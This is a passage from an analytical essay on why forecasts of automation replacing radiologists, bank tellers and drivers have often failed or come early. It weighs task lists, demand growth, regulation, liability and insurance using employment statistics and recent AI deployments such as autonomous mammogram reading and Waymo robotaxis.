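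Having a doctor answer for every reading does not guarantee that the doctor will catch the software's mistakes. In a 2004 experiment, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the software's prompts, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, compared with 68 percent for the other group. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the film showed no cancer.

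Those programs predate deep learning, and newer ones have done much better in breast screening. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. HealthDay (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed an interval cancer, which appears between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the standard group, so the AI-supported method was no worse. The trial's first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the result does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. Weak technology better explains why AI did not replace radiologists in the first years after 2016 than why radiologists still read mammograms now.

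Even good AI tools can add to radiologists' work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort the true alarms from the false. Andrew Moriarity, who heads a radiology practice in Michigan, told Issue Number One that he makes more decisions every day because of AI. At the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, by contrast, Lohr reports that software that measures kidney volume saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes per examination, and she is happy to leave the measurement to it. But the clinic's radiology department also has a 40-person AI team to build and adapt its tools, alongside just over 400 radiologists.

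In Knowable Magazine, Langlotz gives another reason to keep a person involved. If an AI tool finds 95 percent of the lung nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90 percent, the radiologists will still find some that the tool missed, because people and machines make different mistakes. A hospital can therefore have a purely medical reason to keep a human reader even when the tool finds more nodules. That weakens any argument that continued human checks prove a need for accountability.

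### Faster reading and more scans

The best-documented episode of growing demand came before deep learning, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Mousa reports that radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the switch. For patients sent home from emergency departments, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. Imaging use per 1,000 insured Americans rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and no radiologists lost their jobs.

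A 60 percent rise in scans would more than absorb the productivity gain for ordinary X-rays, but not the gain for CT. The comparison is rough because it sets one Canadian hospital against a whole country, and the 60 percent covers every kind of scan. Faster reading probably caused part of the rise. Doctors ordered more scans at each visit rather than seeing many more patients, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

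Much of the recent growth has other causes. Older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and their numbers are increasing. Doctors who fear malpractice suits order scans to protect themselves, and emergency doctors without time for a full examination can order a scan instead. ACR Bulletin describes one large emergency department where use of CT angiography, a scan of the blood vessels, for patients with headache or dizziness rose by 67 percent in five years, while the share of scans that showed anything abnormal fell. The liability of the doctors who order scans adds to radiologists' work, but it does not appear in any list of radiologists' tasks.

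Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiology caseloads grew by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025. If that figure covers all scans, radiologists could have cut the time per scan by a fifth and still worked the same total hours (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so the growth would have hidden even a large gain from AI.

### What radiologists do besides reading

In 2012 researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found that they spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images. According to Mousa, they spent the rest mainly on supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and reviewing orders for scans. If software took over all the reading and nothing else changed, the hospitals would still need 64 percent of the radiologists' hours. The number of scans would have to grow by about 56 percent to keep all of them employed.

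This finding counts strongly against Hinton's advice, but it isn't evidence for the missing functions. Supervising a scan and advising a surgeon are ordinary tasks, and a forecaster with a complete task list would have counted them. *Prediction Machines*, a 2018 book by Gans and two other economists, already listed several tasks that people would keep, including choosing which image to take and overriding the machine. It left open whether radiologists or other specialists would do them.

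The 36 percent may also be out of date. A reader who commented on Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely, reading scans all day with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. Some jobs do consist mostly of reading. Jeff Chang, an emergency radiologist who later co-founded Rad AI, which makes software that helps write radiology reports, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 studies a night. If reading took up 90 percent of such a job, software that did all of it would leave a tenth of the hours, and the number of scans would have to increase tenfold to keep radiologists' hours the same.

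Remote radiologists still sign every report and can still be sued. If their jobs lasted after software could read scans as well as they do, a task list could hardly explain it, but their responsibility for the reports probably would. So employment among remote radiologists would be a better test than employment across the profession of whether functions missing from task lists preserve jobs.

### Who signs and who pays

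The FDA divides imaging software into assistive and autonomous tools. With assistive tools, including those that move urgent scans to the top of the list, a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. The maker only has to show that the tool performs as well as ones already on the market. Autonomous tools need no physician, and their makers must also prove that the software will reject any scan it cannot handle, such as a blurred scan or one from an unusual machine. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, around three-quarters of them for radiology, but only a few of the 1,400 can work without a physician.

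One of these is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and won FDA authorisation in 2018. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises its trial on 900 patients in primary-care offices, where it identified 87 percent of patients with the eye disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of those without it. It may be used only on adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and it requires two sharp photographs. If the quality is poor, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

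Autonomous tools must meet a higher standard partly because the technology is weak and a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Regardless of a tool's accuracy, Medicare and Medicaid (the public scheme for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Malpractice insurers have added exclusions for AI. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could produce many claims at once. Mousa quotes contract wording that covers only interpretations a licensed physician has reviewed, with "no indemnity" for diagnoses that software makes by itself. The insurer Berkley calls its version an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Few hospitals could afford to let software sign reports without coverage.

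US malpractice law also holds the physician responsible whether or not the physician used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University, told the journal that software companies usually face little liability. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed or a cancer if the AI had flagged it. That gives radiologists a reason to check every alarm carefully, including the false ones.

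But a company can take on liability if it wants to sell an autonomous product. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to compensate a clinic for harm from the software's errors, as long as the clinic followed the FDA's conditions. Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions also relies on insurance written for an AI system.

A radiologist's signature was compulsory throughout the decade in which radiologists' numbers grew, but for most of that time software could not have replaced them even without this requirement. As with auditors, the requirement may have made little difference to employment so far. It should start to matter where software is good enough to work alone, and in 2026 some hospital managers said that it already was.

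### The dispute over New York's hospitals

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a panel in New York on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace* reports that he proposed having AI do the first reading of mammograms and radiologists check only the abnormal ones. He asked the other hospital heads on the panel whether there was any reason not to press New York State to allow this. One, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight finances, said it would be a "game-changer".

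David Lubarsky, who heads a hospital network north of the city, said that the network's AI was better than human readers. He said that for women not at high risk, its negative results were wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Few women who are screened have cancer, so a test that called every woman healthy would be wrong only about 60 times in 10,000. Compared with that rate, the AI would miss roughly one cancer in twenty, provided that the hospital has followed the women long enough to find the AI's mistakes.

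Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, answered that reading by AI alone would immediately cause harm and deaths. Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, gave more attention to responsibility in his reply, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. He argues that without the radiologist, the clear chain of accountability disappears. The hospital, the treating doctor and the software company could each blame the others, and vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis. He expects autonomous reading to become viable eventually, but only once there is a way to protect patients when it fails.

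Seth's employer sells to radiologists, so he has a stake in their future. The gap he describes exists under current contracts, but IDx-DR's maker has shown that a vendor can close it. His argument that the savings would be small is harder to rebut. He puts radiologists' salaries at less than one percent of hospital operating costs. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, gave the same share for his own employer. On the county's budget of $9.2 billion, that is under $92 million a year, while the system expects an annual deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also expects plaintiffs' lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to fight any change in the rules.

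Even if New York changed its law, the FDA would still have to clear a product for use without a radiologist, and Medicare would still refuse to pay for its readings. Katz may be right that AI could read many of the mammograms, but no US hospital can demonstrate this in practice under today's rules.

### Screening without a radiologist

Trials of leaving radiologists out of some readings have gone furthest in Europe, where screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram and nearly all the results are normal. In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, researchers put 31,301 women's mammograms through both standard double reading and an AI strategy. Under the AI strategy, no radiologist would read the exams that the software rated low-risk, and two radiologists would read the others with AI support. This cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6 percent and raised the number of cancers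 found from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women (results reprinted in Cancer.fr, 2026). It also raised the number of women called back by 14.8 percent, and so failed the trial's test on recalls.

According to ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, every mammogram in the trial also had the usual two readings. Researchers could therefore see what the software would have missed, but no woman depended on the software alone. The trial is strong evidence about accuracy, but it does not show how patients, courts or insurers would react to a cancer missed on a mammogram that no person had read.

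In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received an EU certificate for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining exams. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that in the company's main study, which covered 463,094 women in Germany, the AI only supported radiologists, who still read every exam. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

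Vara attributes the certificate mainly to a monitoring system rather than to the accuracy of its algorithm. The system tracks changes in equipment, cancers found and women called back at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if the figures go outside set limits. The company has thus built maintenance into the product, but the safeguard depends on radiologists being available. With a cut in workload as large as Córdoba's, a site that went back to double reading would need almost three times as many readings. Vara does not explain in its account who would pay if the software cleared a mammogram that showed cancer.

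Other companies are working on chest X-rays and whole reports. Sectra, a Swedish maker of imaging software, has bought Oxipit, whose AI clears normal chest exams by itself, according to SIIM's *AI in Practice*. In Britain, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider whether hospitals could do without the human reader for such images in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. US products do not yet replace the reader. First Read, a tool from the Israeli company Aidoc, drafts a complete report. In June 2026 the FDA gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation for chest X-rays, which speeds up review (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). The tool was still investigational at the end of November, when Aidoc released a study of more than 20,000 cases, and its drafts are preliminary.

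Vara expects no screening programme to switch immediately, because national guidelines decide whether programmes are allowed to. The EU's requirement of human oversight for AI in medical devices does not apply until August 2028, so European countries will have access to the same certified software under different national rules. Comparing how many radiologists their screening programmes employ in a few years would come close to a direct test of how much those rules matter. However, countries short of radiologists are also likely to be the first to relax their rules.

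## Bank tellers, cash machines and mobile banking

Forecasts that automation would replace bank tellers go back more than fifty years, compared with ten for radiologists. Chemical Bank installed the first US cash machine on Long Island in 1969, and the country had about 100,000 machines by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines took over two of the tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and taking deposits. *ATMs didn't reduce tellers, but today's tech will*, a blog post by the software vendor MX, cites a 1973 New York Times article in which experts expected cash machines to replace up to 75 percent of tellers.

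Customers were wary at first. David Oks (2026) writes in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that early machines sometimes swallowed cards or paid out the wrong amount. In 1977, when Citibank was spending $50 million on machines, a reporter at a branch in Queens saw most customers wait in line for a teller instead. The distrust didn't last. A machine transaction took about 30 seconds at any hour and cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for one with a teller.

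### Why teller jobs held up until the 2000s

The economist James Bessen gives the best-known explanation in *Toil and Technology* (2015). He argues that because machines handled much of the cash, a bank could run a branch with fewer people, and the average urban branch fell from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks used the savings to open more branches and compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. The remaining tellers spent less time on cash and more on selling financial services, especially to small businesses, whose needs a machine often could not meet.

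In Bessen's figures, the number of branches rose 43 percent while tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13. The total number of tellers therefore fell 7 percent (1.43 × 13/20 = 0.93). If the number of branches had stayed the same, the total would have fallen 35 percent.

Bessen argued more generally in a 2016 article for the World Economic Forum that completely automating a job must reduce employment, but partial automation can raise it, even if machines do most of the work. In the 19th century, machines automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, and the number of weavers still grew. This required output to rise roughly fiftyfold.

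The evidence for the teller story is weaker than its fame suggests. *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches* (Hannan and Hanweck, 2008) reports the same 20, 13 and 43 percent, but its 20 and 13 cover all staff in a commercial bank's branch, including managers and loan officers. National totals support this reading. *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan) reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers that year, or about six per branch.

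The 43 percent figure also covers only commercial banks, which replaced many savings associations (lenders that specialise in home loans) between 1988 and 2006. Hannan and Hanweck found that urban branches increased by only 13 percent when both kinds of institution are included.

They then examined which factors accompanied branch growth in more than 2,000 local markets between 1988 and 2004, after removing changes common to the whole country. A 10 percent rise in an urban market's population was associated with about 7 percent more branches, and a 10 percent rise in income per person with about 6 percent more. The US population grew by 21 percent between 1988 and 2005, and total real disposable income by 66 percent. Together, those increases would imply about 38 percent more branches, almost three times the actual growth. This is a rough calculation, because the method removes nationwide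 changes, including the spread of cash machines. But a larger and richer population could have supported the new branches even without cheaper staffing.

Deregulation also helped increase the number of branches. Many states had restricted where banks could open them, and Hannan and Hanweck found that full statewide branching rights were associated with about 10 percent more branches in urban markets and 5 percent more in rural ones. In Illinois, which had been especially restrictive, the number of banking offices rose by about 66 percent between 1994 and 2006.

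One result does fit Bessen's account. In markets where the number of branches grew faster than average, staff per branch also shrank faster than average, though Hannan and Hanweck make no claim about which caused which. Bessen is right that tellers kept their jobs while the machines spread, but it remains uncertain how many new branches banks opened because of the machines. Growing demand, looser rules and the tasks that machines could not do would be enough to explain why teller jobs survived those years, without accountability or trust.

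### The decline since 2007

Hannan and Hanweck report that three researchers predicted in 1996 that cash machines and online banking would lead banks to close many branches. Instead, banks added branches for more than a decade. Even in 2018, Anenberg, Chang and colleagues asked in *The Branch Puzzle* why so many branches remained when other businesses whose services had moved online had closed far more of their premises.

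The number of tellers was already falling by then. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 526,750 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*, 607,960 in the May 2007 edition, 544,150 in the May 2011 edition and 423,570 in May 2020. Its current profile of the occupation, *Tellers*, puts the number at 339,200 in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 percent, to 294,500, by 2035. That would be a fall of about half since 2007, well short of the 75 percent cut that experts expected in 1973.

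The bureau's earlier forecast projected 567,300 tellers for 2020, slightly more than in 2010, but the actual number was about a quarter lower than projected. The bureau had anticipated the cause, since the same forecast mentions that online and mobile banking would keep customers away from the teller window.

Oks argues that mobile banking eliminated teller jobs in a way that cash machines had not. Cash machines took over a task inside the branch, but customers still came in, so banks could give tellers other work. Once customers could pay, check a balance and deposit a cheque by phone, they had little reason to visit, which reduced demand even for the tasks that no machine could do. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Oks concludes that workers lose their jobs when a technology replaces the whole way of providing a service, and seldom when it automates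 tasks within the old one.

Online banking on home computers had not already had this effect, probably partly because customers still had to mail paper cheques or take them to the bank. According to Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, a 2003 law, the Check 21 Act, helped make deposits by phone possible. It gave a printed copy of a cheque's image the same standing as the original. In this case the rule changed several years before smartphones arrived, so adoption had to wait for the device.

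Oks's dates fit the evidence less well. He writes that teller employment was roughly the same in 2010 as in 2007, then fell from 332,000 to 164,000 by 2022, but his figures cover only full-time tellers. The bureau's totals, which include part-timers, fell by more than 10 percent between May 2007 and May 2011, before mobile banking was common. That drop was almost a quarter of the decline from 2007 to 2025.

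Closures do not account for all the lost jobs either. Narayanan and colleagues report that banks have closed about 20,000 more branches than they have opened since 2010. At six tellers each, that comes to roughly 120,000 jobs, a little more than half of the 220,000 lost between 2010 and 2025. The estimate is crude, because the branch figures stop in 2023 and the teller count includes credit unions. The other jobs were lost at branches that stayed open, which went from about six tellers each to about five.

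Fewer visits would explain much of this thinner staffing, but machines inside the branch also contributed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects further reductions from cash machines that issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and from video kiosks that let one teller serve several branches. The bureau noted about warehouses in an earlier article that automation can start to eliminate jobs once demand stops growing. Cash machines may have been reducing the need for tellers all along, while new branches offset the reduction.

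### Mergers, the financial crisis and low interest rates

The timing is wrong for bank mergers to have caused the turn in branch numbers. Narayanan and colleagues show that the number of US banks fell steadily for decades while the number of branches kept rising until 2010. Mergers can reduce the number of branches locally, since two banks that merge may not need two branches on the same street. Hannan and Hanweck cite research on the years 1975 to 1995 that found this effect where the merging banks had branches in the same postal area, and none where they did not.

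Mondres (2021) argues in *The Myth of the Disappearing Bank Branch* that consolidation has not reduced customers' access, citing a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study in which the average distance to a branch in rural areas fell from 4.6 miles in 2000 to 4.3 in 2020. Mondres was writing for the bankers' trade association. The period also covers a decade of branch openings followed by a decade of closures, so the distance may well have grown in the second decade.

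The financial crisis of 2008 probably explains some of the early losses, and it may also have had a slower effect through interest rates. Banks gather deposits to invest them, so a branch is worth less when investments pay little. Hannan and Hanweck estimated that a 10 percent rise in the return on a bank's assets went with about 3 percent more urban branches. If the return fell by half, the same estimate would imply about 20 percent fewer branches, close to the whole decline since 2010. Interest rates were near zero for much of that period. They rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, but banks still closed more branches than they opened in both years.

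The stronger evidence that phones contributed to branch closures is where those closures happened. Narayanan and colleagues sorted branches into ten groups by how readily local depositors move their money when interest rates change. In recent years banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year in the most responsive areas and less than 2 percent in the least responsive. People in the responsive areas tend to be younger, better educated and quicker to bank by phone. Banks closed more than 4,000 branches in 2020, and phone-location data show that branch visits fell most in financially sophisticated areas between 2019 and 2021.

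Both kinds of area had the same banking apps and federal laws, so the difference was whether customers were willing to bank without a branch.

### Where the work of the branch went

Besides processing transactions, branch staff verified who customers were, kept cash safe and dealt with mistakes. Ordinary task lists include some of this work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, lists checking a customer's identity and counting the cash drawer at the start and end of a shift, and it notes that head tellers may sort out errors in accounts. But a task list leaves out who bears the loss when one of these steps goes wrong.

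Software took over identity checks from tellers, who compared signatures or faces. A cash machine reads a card and asks for a code, and a phone app may ask for a fingerprint. Any of these checks can fail, and in the US the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 largely settled who pays when a thief gets through. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days generally loses no more than $50, and the bank covers the rest. Brookings credits this protection with helping cash machines to spread. The law also gave banks a reason to build fraud departments, which look for unusual payments that no single teller would have seen.

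The federal government has insured bank deposits since 1934, so customers no longer depend on a vault or a solid-looking building to feel that their savings are safe. The insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, whether or not the bank has branches. It covers the failure of a bank but not of a company that stands between the bank and its customers. When one such company, Synapse, went bankrupt in 2024, tens of thousands of finance app users lost access to their money.

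Complaints moved mostly to call centres. Oks says mobile banking created jobs for customer service representatives and for the software developers who build and maintain the apps. Across all industries, the number of customer service representatives rose by 32 percent between 2008 and 2018, almost twice as fast as the bureau had projected, though its figures don't show how many of the new ones worked for banks. Oks describes the customer service work as a low-skill replacement for a mid-skill job, but in the bureau's 2025 figures representatives' median pay is slightly higher than tellers' ($44,770 compared with $43,030), and both jobs normally require a high school diploma.

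The branch was also where a banker got to know borrowers. Narayanan and colleagues find that lending now has little influence on which branches banks keep.

Mobile banking has not fully replaced the teller's role in preventing fraud. A teller can ask a frightened customer why he wants $9,000 in cash, and may stop a fraud by doing so. A banking app can show a warning, but if the customer sends the money himself, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 generally does not require the bank to refund it.

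These changes limit what the missing functions can explain. A forecaster in 1973 who had listed identity, custody, liability and complaints would have had good reason to doubt that machines would soon replace three-quarters of tellers, and would have been right for more than thirty years. But the forecaster would have been wrong to conclude that these functions made the job safe, because banks and the government still provide nearly all of them with far fewer tellers. A forecast that omits a function can predict job losses too early, but employment can still fall once someone designs a service that provides the function in another way, as happened with travel agents.

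Oks expects AI to follow the same pattern, with disappointing gains while companies fit it into existing jobs and much larger job losses once firms organise themselves around it. His rule is hard to test, because after any large loss of jobs someone can say that the way of providing the service had changed. Some cases also seem to contradict it. The number of postal workers who sort and process mail fell by 56 percent between 1999 and 2018. People were sending fewer letters, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics also points to sorting machines, which took over a task inside a postal system that otherwise worked much as before.

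## Driverless vehicles and the predicted loss of driving jobs

Driving looks easier to automate than a bank teller's job, because a single task fills most of the day. Frey and Osborne expected truck driving to be automated soon. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?* (2017) collected several forecasts of lost driving jobs. The Center for Global Policy Solutions, a research group, estimated that a rapid switch to driverless vehicles would eliminate more than four million jobs, including those of truck, bus, taxi and delivery drivers. Goldman Sachs thought losses could reach 25,000 jobs a month. The boldest forecasters expected fully autonomous vehicles to be common within three to five years, or by 2022 at the latest.

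Only the last of these forecasts has clearly failed. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* estimated the effects of a rapid change but did not predict one. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that Goldman expected the change over the next decade or so, but FreightWaves reported that the bank expected the heaviest losses, 300,000 jobs a year, in about 25 years.

So far the number of driving jobs has grown. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,704,520 heavy truck drivers on employers' payrolls in May 2016. WageDex's *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers Salary*, which reprints the same survey for May 2025, gives 2,062,040, a rise of 21 percent. Including the self-employed, there were about 2.2 million in 2024, according to the bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*. The bureau's *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* adds 1.5 million delivery jobs, and its *Taxi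 Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* adds 456,000 jobs in 2025, including ride-hailing drivers. These add up to about 4.2 million jobs, roughly as many as "Stick Shift" estimated to be at risk.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of 4 percent for heavy truck drivers, 8 percent for delivery drivers and 9 percent for the taxi group over ten years. These figures are weak evidence about the effect of driverless vehicles, because the bureau assumes in its *Employment Projections* (2026) that technology will advance at its historical pace. It adds that its method is unlikely to give reasonable results if progress becomes much faster.

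### What truck drivers do besides driving

In 2016 an automated truck delivered 50,000 cans of beer in Colorado. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* soon objected that talk of mass job losses ignored much of what truckers do. Gittleman and Monaco (2019), who both worked at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, supported this objection with figures in *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete*, which summarises their study of truck-driving jobs.

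Truck drivers inspect the vehicle and its load, secure the cargo, keep records and deal with customers, and many also load and unload. Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs* reports a study which found that 42 percent of tractor-trailer jobs require heavy strength, and that nobody was widely testing machines for loading trucks. Sensors can detect a soft tyre or an unbalanced load, but a person has to fix it. If a truck with nobody on board breaks down, someone must go out to repair it and guard the cargo.

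Some of these tasks, such as logging hours, would disappear with the driver. Drivers keep logs because federal rules limit them to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by 10 hours off. A driver who uses the whole allowance spends 79 percent of the working day at the wheel, so a machine that only drove would leave about a fifth of the hours to people. But the machine could keep driving through the night, which gives freight companies a strong reason to find someone else to do the remaining work.

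Gittleman and Monaco concluded that automation threatened about 450,000 truck drivers rather than the 3 million in many headlines. The non-driving work plays no part in that calculation, which has two steps:

- **Counting the right drivers.** The 3 million included drivers of light delivery trucks and people who sell goods from their vehicles. Only 1.7 million drove tractor-trailers in 2016, so this step removes 1.3 million.
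- **Keeping only long routes.** Companies were developing trucks that would drive themselves on highways, with people handling the local stretches at each end. About a quarter of heavy trucks were used for hauls of 201 miles or more, and a quarter of 1.7 million is roughly 425,000, close to the published figure. This step removes about another 1.25 million.

Both steps are open to doubt. The first removes people who still drive for a living and could lose their work to a driverless van. The second uses a 2002 federal survey that counted trucks, because there was no reliable data on which drivers worked long routes. According to the bureau's profile of the occupation, most tractor-trailer drivers are long-haul drivers. If half of the 1.7 million drivers worked long routes, 850,000 would be at risk.

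Other researchers also reached lower numbers by asking where a truck could drive itself. FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead* reports that Steve Viscelli, a sociologist who has studied trucking, estimated that about 294,000 jobs were most at risk, all of them long-distance jobs with few specialised tasks. Working Partnerships USA, which co-published his report, adds that the industry might create more freight jobs than it lost. According to SupplyChainBrain, Parth Vaishnav of the University of Michigan and a co-author found that driverless trucks could replace 10 percent of human driving if companies used them only in the Sun Belt, and half of the country's trucking hours if companies used them everywhere in the warmer months.

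### Robotaxis and driverless trucks in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the US. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 and would reach a million by early 2026 if that pace continued. Growth was slower, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. If a full-time driver gives 80 rides a week, half a million rides are the work of about 6,250 drivers, or 3 percent of the 204,200 taxi and ride-hailing drivers in the federal count.

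Waymo compares its record with the crashes that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Over more than 270 million miles to the end of June 2026, its cars were in 82 percent fewer crashes that caused an injury, regardless of who was at fault. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. There were 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries, or about 3 instead of 58. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since there is only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven on US roads.

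The company chose the method, but independent researchers have found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026).

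These results may not carry over to freeways, because an earlier edition of Waymo's safety page used a human benchmark for ordinary streets. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 and that, in a separate incident, another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The department said earlier corrective actions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries.

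The order covers only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

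Driverless freight is much smaller and runs mainly in Texas, where some trucks now have no backup driver (Mogg, *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*). The leading company, Aurora, had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). A long-haul driver covers roughly 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's total is about what four or five drivers cover in a year. One carrier, Hirschbach, has agreed to buy 500 trucks equipped with Aurora's system. Aurora's production partner aims to be building trucks at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

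Even if each of those trucks did the work of three people, a year's production would replace 3,000 drivers, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 237,600 openings a year for heavy truck drivers, mostly to replace people who leave. Aurora's competitor Kodiak still had a safety observer in its trucks between Dallas and Houston in September 2026. Kodiak said the observers were not having to take control, and planned to remove them by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026)).

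### Who took over the driver's other duties

A taxi driver holds a licence, pays the fines, notices a warning light, cleans the seats and calls the police after a crash. A company that runs driverless taxis has to do all of this itself or pay someone to do it.

A 2017 Texas law makes the owner of an automated driving system the vehicle's operator for the purpose of traffic laws, whether or not anyone is on board. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice of the violation.

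The state's strongest sanction is its control over the company's permit. A court that suspends a careless driver's licence stops one person from driving, but the DMV's order in November applied to all of Waymo's cars in California. That makes sense when they all run the same software and three of them had entered the same closure. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems.

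Liability was easier to transfer for driverless cars than in radiology, where malpractice insurers have written exclusions for AI. California requires companies to show that they can pay up to $5 million for damage, through insurance or otherwise, before they test or deploy driverless cars. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's safety research includes work with Swiss Re, which insures other insurers. Insurers have long experience with the cost of car crashes, and a fleet that records every mile gives them better data than most drivers do.

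Remote staff now make some of the judgements that a driver used to make. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a scene, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, who answers or suggests a route while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. One person can help many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Human drivers would have treated each dark junction as a four-way stop without asking anyone. Waymo said its cars had sent so many requests for confirmation that its staff were slow to answer.

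Maintenance costs more than the usual comparison with a ride-hailing driver suggests. Ride-hailing drivers normally use their own cars and pay for fuel and repairs, so the app company doesn't have to organise this work. Waymo has to run depots where people clean, charge and repair the cars and look after their sensors. It has also paid gig workers to close doors that passengers left open. The maps need maintenance too. Quartz reports that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, and a construction closure makes part of the map wrong overnight.

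Companies also report crashes, as drivers do. Since 2021, federal safety authorities have required reports of crashes involving automated driving systems, and Waymo's crash statistics draw on the same data. Poor reporting can bring severe penalties. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it concluded that the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

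### Technology, demand and permission

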